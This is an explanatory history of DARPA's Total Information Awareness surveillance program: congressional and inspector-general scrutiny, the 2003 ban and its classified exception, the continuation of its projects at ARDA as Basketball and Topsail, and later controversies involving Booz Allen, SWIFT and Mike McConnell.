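Senator Charles Grassley came closest to getting an official answer. On November 22, 2002, he asked the Pentagon's inspector general, Joseph Schmitz, for a complete review of TIA. His office published the letter in *Grassley Requests Information on Defense Total Information Awareness Program* (2002). Among other things, he asked how DARPA had chosen TIA for funding and selected Poindexter to lead it.

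Grassley also asked Schmitz to review the award of "the consultant contract for Admiral Poindexter." He didn't explain what he meant. Poindexter was by then a salaried government official, so Grassley may have been thinking of Poindexter's earlier work through Syntek, or may have misunderstood Poindexter's position.

The inquiry soon narrowed to privacy. Government Executive's *FBI, Defense in talks about controversial surveillance technology* (2003) reports that Schmitz told Grassley in January 2003 that he would audit whether TIA had proper controls on access to personal information. Grassley was now more worried about DARPA's contacts with the FBI. He described his request to the Senate on January 17, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record (2003), and spoke of TIA's purposes and of controls to keep it from being used on Americans, but did not mention how Poindexter got the job.

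The auditors from the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General could have looked into conflicts of interest fairly easily. Between January and October 2003 they interviewed staff of the IAO and of DARPA's contract office, and they read the solicitation, the agreements for TIA's architecture and the supporting documents. But they had set out to examine privacy controls, and their findings do not cover Syntek, Sharkey or the choice of contractors. Schmitz's office also replied to the senators by letter, and may have discussed Poindexter's selection in it.

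DARPA's ethics practices got more attention eight years later because of a different director, Regina Dugan. Dugan, who took over the agency in 2009, had co-founded RedXDefense, a company that held DARPA contracts. Her father ran the company, and it owed her $250,000. She had recused herself from its dealings with the agency, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in a 2011 letter, *Pentagon Watchdog Should Investigate DARPA Conflicts*, that this might not be enough, because only one layer of management separated the director from program managers, who might find it hard to ignore her interests. The argument would apply at least as strongly to the head of a single office, such as Poindexter.

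The group also found that the inspector general's most recent public audit of DARPA's contracting processes dated from 1997, so by the group's account no such audit covered the TIA years. The 1997 audit criticized contracting officers for awarding 13 of 18 contracts without documented reviews of the proposed costs.

The inspector general's response to the group, published in 2013, shows what a proper review of Poindexter's position would have involved. The auditors sampled 40 of DARPA's 204 senior employees and checked their financial disclosures, ethics training and 53 documents meant to deal with possible conflicts. In 39 of the documents, employees disqualified themselves from matters involving particular companies. In another nine, supervisors decided whether someone with an apparent conflict could take part. They allowed it in four cases and brought in a replacement in five.

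The auditors also examined a complaint that people from BAE Systems and AlphaTech, a company BAE had bought, had moved in and out of one DARPA office while BAE won too many contracts. AlphaTech had two approved proposals under TIA. For 12 competitions, the auditors looked for a list of the reviewers, a briefing on conflicts of interest, signed statements from the reviewers that they had no conflicts, written evaluations and a record of who approved the choice. One competition had no list of reviewers and no briefing, and another lacked the signed statements. But the auditors concluded that DARPA had generally followed the rules and that former BAE employees had not exerted undue influence. Because they found no sign of bias, they did not check whether BAE's share of the contracts was disproportionate.

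Three of the authorizations the auditors found allowed former BAE employees to work on matters involving BAE within a year of leaving the company. Poindexter would have needed the same kind of document to work on matters involving Syntek in 2002. DARPA's files may no longer show whether he had one. The agency had to keep financial disclosure reports for only six years, and the auditors could not get full records even for an employee who had left in 2005. Poindexter left in 2003, so DARPA was free to discard his disclosure forms before the watchdog group wrote its letter.

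## What became of the contracts after Congress ended the program?

Two of TIA's main parts continued after Congress voted to end the program in September 2003. They moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research body at National Security Agency headquarters, and Hicks and SAIC had contracts to work on them. The law that ended TIA also authorized some work of this kind, so the move did not necessarily bypass Congress.

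### What the law ended and what it allowed

Section 8131 of the defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004 barred all agencies from committing money to TIA from that act or any other. It defined TIA to include the program under both of its names, any successor at DARPA or elsewhere in the government, and the individual components that DARPA had developed. The section's text appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003).

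The same section made an exception for a program called "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence." Congress authorized it, paid for it from the foreign intelligence budget and described it in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy the tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work that was conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not U.S. citizens. These limits did not apply to research. An agency could apparently deploy the tools inside the United States if none of its targets were U.S. citizens.

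House and Senate negotiators told DARPA to close the IAO immediately. They let DARPA keep four of the office's research projects, which dealt with early signs of biological attack, wargaming, and speech and text in foreign languages.

"The lights are out," said Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had helped lead the fight against TIA. He knew about the exception, but said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) that it would not lead to spying on law-abiding Americans on American soil. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004), an Associated Press story from February 2004, reported that some of Poindexter's projects had gone to intelligence offices. The projects' new names did not become public for another two years.

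### Basketball

Shane Harris revealed most of the details in National Journal (2006), using documents and unnamed intelligence sources. Hicks's prototype went to ARDA. Brian Sharkey told the firm's subcontractors that Congress's vote had left everyone unsure about the future of their work. Fortunately, he wrote, "a new sponsor has come forward," and much of the work could continue under the name "Basketball." Another Hicks employee, Marc Swedenburg, reminded the staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion."

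Harris's sources confirmed that ARDA was the sponsor. He also found Basketball in a Pentagon report on cooperative agreements and other transactions for fiscal 2004, which described it as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system for early warning and decision-making." The contract documents for Hicks's 2002 award used the same words. The matching descriptions and Sharkey's message leave little doubt that Basketball was the TIA prototype under a new name.

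The Pentagon report also supports the earlier inference that DARPA bought the prototype through an other transaction agreement, because these annual reports leave out ordinary procurement contracts. The following year's edition, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Cooperative Agreements and Other Transactions Entered into During FY2005* (2006), covers agreements made during the year. If the 2004 edition did the same, Hicks probably signed a new agreement or an amendment after Congress had acted. The 2005 edition also lists an $18.5 million "Research TIA" with IBM, but "TIA" here means "technology investment agreement," not Total Information Awareness.

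Basketball was fully funded until at least September 2004, according to National Journal, which did not give the amount. It was tested at a research center that ARDA ran jointly with SAIC, Hicks's owner. Harris could not establish whether the work continued after 2004, and SAIC declined to comment.

ARDA also took over the experimental network where agencies tried out TIA's tools. By August 2003 the network had 320 users, and agencies were testing the tools on real intelligence. Government Executive reported that ARDA renamed the network the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration and kept to the old schedule of experiments. Some of TIA's research continued in secret after the vote, but ARDA dropped both the multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy protections that DARPA had planned and work on audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse.

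### Topsail

The second project was Genoa II, which became Topsail at ARDA. Newsweek had published the name Topsail two weeks before Harris's article and called the project the core of TIA, in a passage quoted in *TIA Reboots* (2006). Harris more precisely identifies the prototype as the core and Genoa II as a companion program whose tools would eventually feed into it.

SAIC won a $3.7 million contract under Topsail in October 2005. The government's announcement described the goal as helping teams of analysts and policy staff anticipate and pre-empt terrorist threats. National Journal found that this description matched the old one of Genoa II almost word for word. SAIC's 2003 award under TIA was for similar tools, but no document found so far shows whether that work also moved to ARDA.

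By February 2006, Topsail was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds," according to the Air Force laboratory that administered its contracts. SAIC may therefore have received less than the $3.7 million.

### A banned program or a permitted one?

Harris had a good case when he wrote that Congress had stopped TIA "in name only." Hicks went on building the same prototype, and the projects got new names, apparently to hide what they were. Section 8131 also covered successor programs and individual components, so renaming the projects or moving them to another agency would not have exempted them from the ban.

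But the ban did not apply to the program in the classified annex, and both Basketball and Topsail fit that program's title well. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, Harris called the exception "sort of a loophole." He later wrote in Government Executive that the program Congress had exempted was TIA. Outsiders can't check this without the annex, but it is the likelier explanation because ARDA took over the work soon after Congress had set aside money for tools of this type. Hicks and SAIC seem to have continued much of the work Congress had publicly ended, probably with congressional funding.

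### The Senate hearing and the NSA's eavesdropping

By early 2006 the NSA faced criticism for eavesdropping without warrants on people in the United States whom it linked to terrorists abroad. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing that February, Wyden asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, both said they didn't know. General Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and a former head of the NSA, replied, "Senator, I would like to answer you in closed session."

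Harris told Democracy Now! he presumed that Hayden's private answer was yes. Hayden knew about TIA, since Poindexter had met him in late 2002 and the NSA had joined the experimental network soon afterwards. But Hayden's public reply shows only that he considered the subject too sensitive for an open hearing.

No public document shows that the NSA used TIA's tools in its domestic eavesdropping. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, told National Journal that the agency had not done so as part of his research, but that he could not speak to what it did separately. Two former officials later told Government Executive that the NSA had tried some of the tools on its own, apparently without telling Poindexter's staff. One of the officials said the tools crashed under the volume of data. The article does not establish whether that data came from the domestic program.

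*The Total Information Awareness Project Lives On* (Williams, 2006), a Technology Review article, went further in its summary, which stated that the technology was "probably in use" at the NSA. Popp thought it plausible that such tools would be useful for the eavesdropping, and the former manager of Genoa II said ARDA was interested in analyzing large amounts of phone and e-mail traffic. This gives the NSA a reason to use the tools, but the only reported trial of them failed.

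### Booz Allen and the bank records

The evidence that Booz Allen's TIA work continued is much weaker. A news story reposted in Crooks and Liars' *More Shake Ups for the Bush Administration* (2007) reported that the firm had won at least $50 million in Pentagon contracts since November 2005, some involving "remnants" of TIA. No contract found so far confirms the connection to TIA.

Booz Allen's past work on TIA came up in two later disputes. The first concerned SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that handles international banking transactions. In June 2006 the press revealed that the U.S. government had been searching SWIFT's data since shortly after September 11. Booz Allen was the outside auditor, whose job was to review records of the searches to make sure they were appropriate.

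European data protection regulators asked two privacy groups to look into Booz Allen. The resulting memo, ACLU and Privacy International's *Booz Allen Not An Independent Check On SWIFT Surveillance* (2006), cited TIA as one reason to doubt the firm's independence. The memo wrongly attributed to TIA all 13 DARPA contracts that the Center for Public Integrity had counted since 1997. It also listed Grey Burkhart's study of new laws among the firm's TIA tasks, although he had done it for a homeland security team.

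These mistakes do little to weaken the main argument, which did not depend on TIA. According to the memo, Booz Allen had received more than $3 billion from the Pentagon between 1998 and 2003, and its executives included former heads of the CIA and the NSA. An auditor with that much government business had a reason to avoid offending the government, regardless of any work it had done for Poindexter. Booz Allen rejected the criticism, and its spokeswoman said clients were buying "independence and objectivity." But a European Union panel found no independent supervision of the searches, according to Salon's *The spy who came in from the boardroom* (2007).

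### Mike McConnell's nomination

In January 2007 President Bush chose Mike McConnell, a Booz Allen senior vice president and former NSA director, to succeed Negroponte. Newsweek, quoted in *New Spy Chief's "Total Information" Ties* (2007), reported that he had been "a key figure" in making Booz Allen and SAIC the prime contractors on TIA. Its sources were unnamed officials in the intelligence agencies and at Booz Allen. A longtime associate, evidently guessing, thought Poindexter had "probably" entrusted the program to McConnell. Aides to Wyden and Senator Russ Feingold said they would examine his role carefully.

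Newsweek's description fits SAIC, as the owner of Hicks, better than Booz Allen, since at least three companies had larger TIA awards than Booz Allen. Newsweek also put Booz Allen's TIA contracts at $63 million, which is probably a slight misstatement of the $62 million ceiling on one contract. Salon repeated the $63 million figure and credited it to the ACLU, but the ACLU's memo doesn't include it.

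McConnell's finances posed a more immediate problem. The Associated Press (2007) found that he earned almost $2 million a year at Booz Allen and owned between $1 million and $5 million of its stock. As Director of National Intelligence, he would oversee agencies that hired the firm. The White House promised that he would sell his holdings, and Booz Allen promised barriers to prevent conflicts of interest over contracts. Wyden said he would ask at the hearing about McConnell's work with contractors. The committee then backed the nomination unanimously, and the Senate confirmed him on February 7 (Congressional Record, *Nomination of John M. McConnell to Be DNI*, 2007). He returned to Booz Allen as a senior vice president in 2009.

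### The four firms afterwards

SAIC split in two in September 2013. The original corporation renamed itself Leidos and kept most of the national security, health and engineering work. It spun off much of its government services and information technology business as a new company, which took the SAIC name. Today's SAIC is not the corporation that owned Hicks in 2002, although it does related work. SAIC (2026) advertises a military system, developed with Amazon's cloud computing business, that combines more than 800 data feeds from the United States and Canada. There is no evidence that this system descends from TIA.

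The two smaller firms are harder to follow. Published accounts of TIA do not trace Hicks past 2006, and they contain even less about Syntek.

Booz Allen grew, and in 2008 the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, bought a majority of its government business. Its consulting work for private companies became a separate firm. Booz Allen sold shares to the public in 2010. Three years later Edward Snowden, a Booz Allen employee working as an NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of the agency's secret documents. The leak revived the argument over SWIFT, and emptywheel's blog post *SWIFT* cited the old ACLU memo to dispute two writers who had presented the bank searches as a model of careful oversight.
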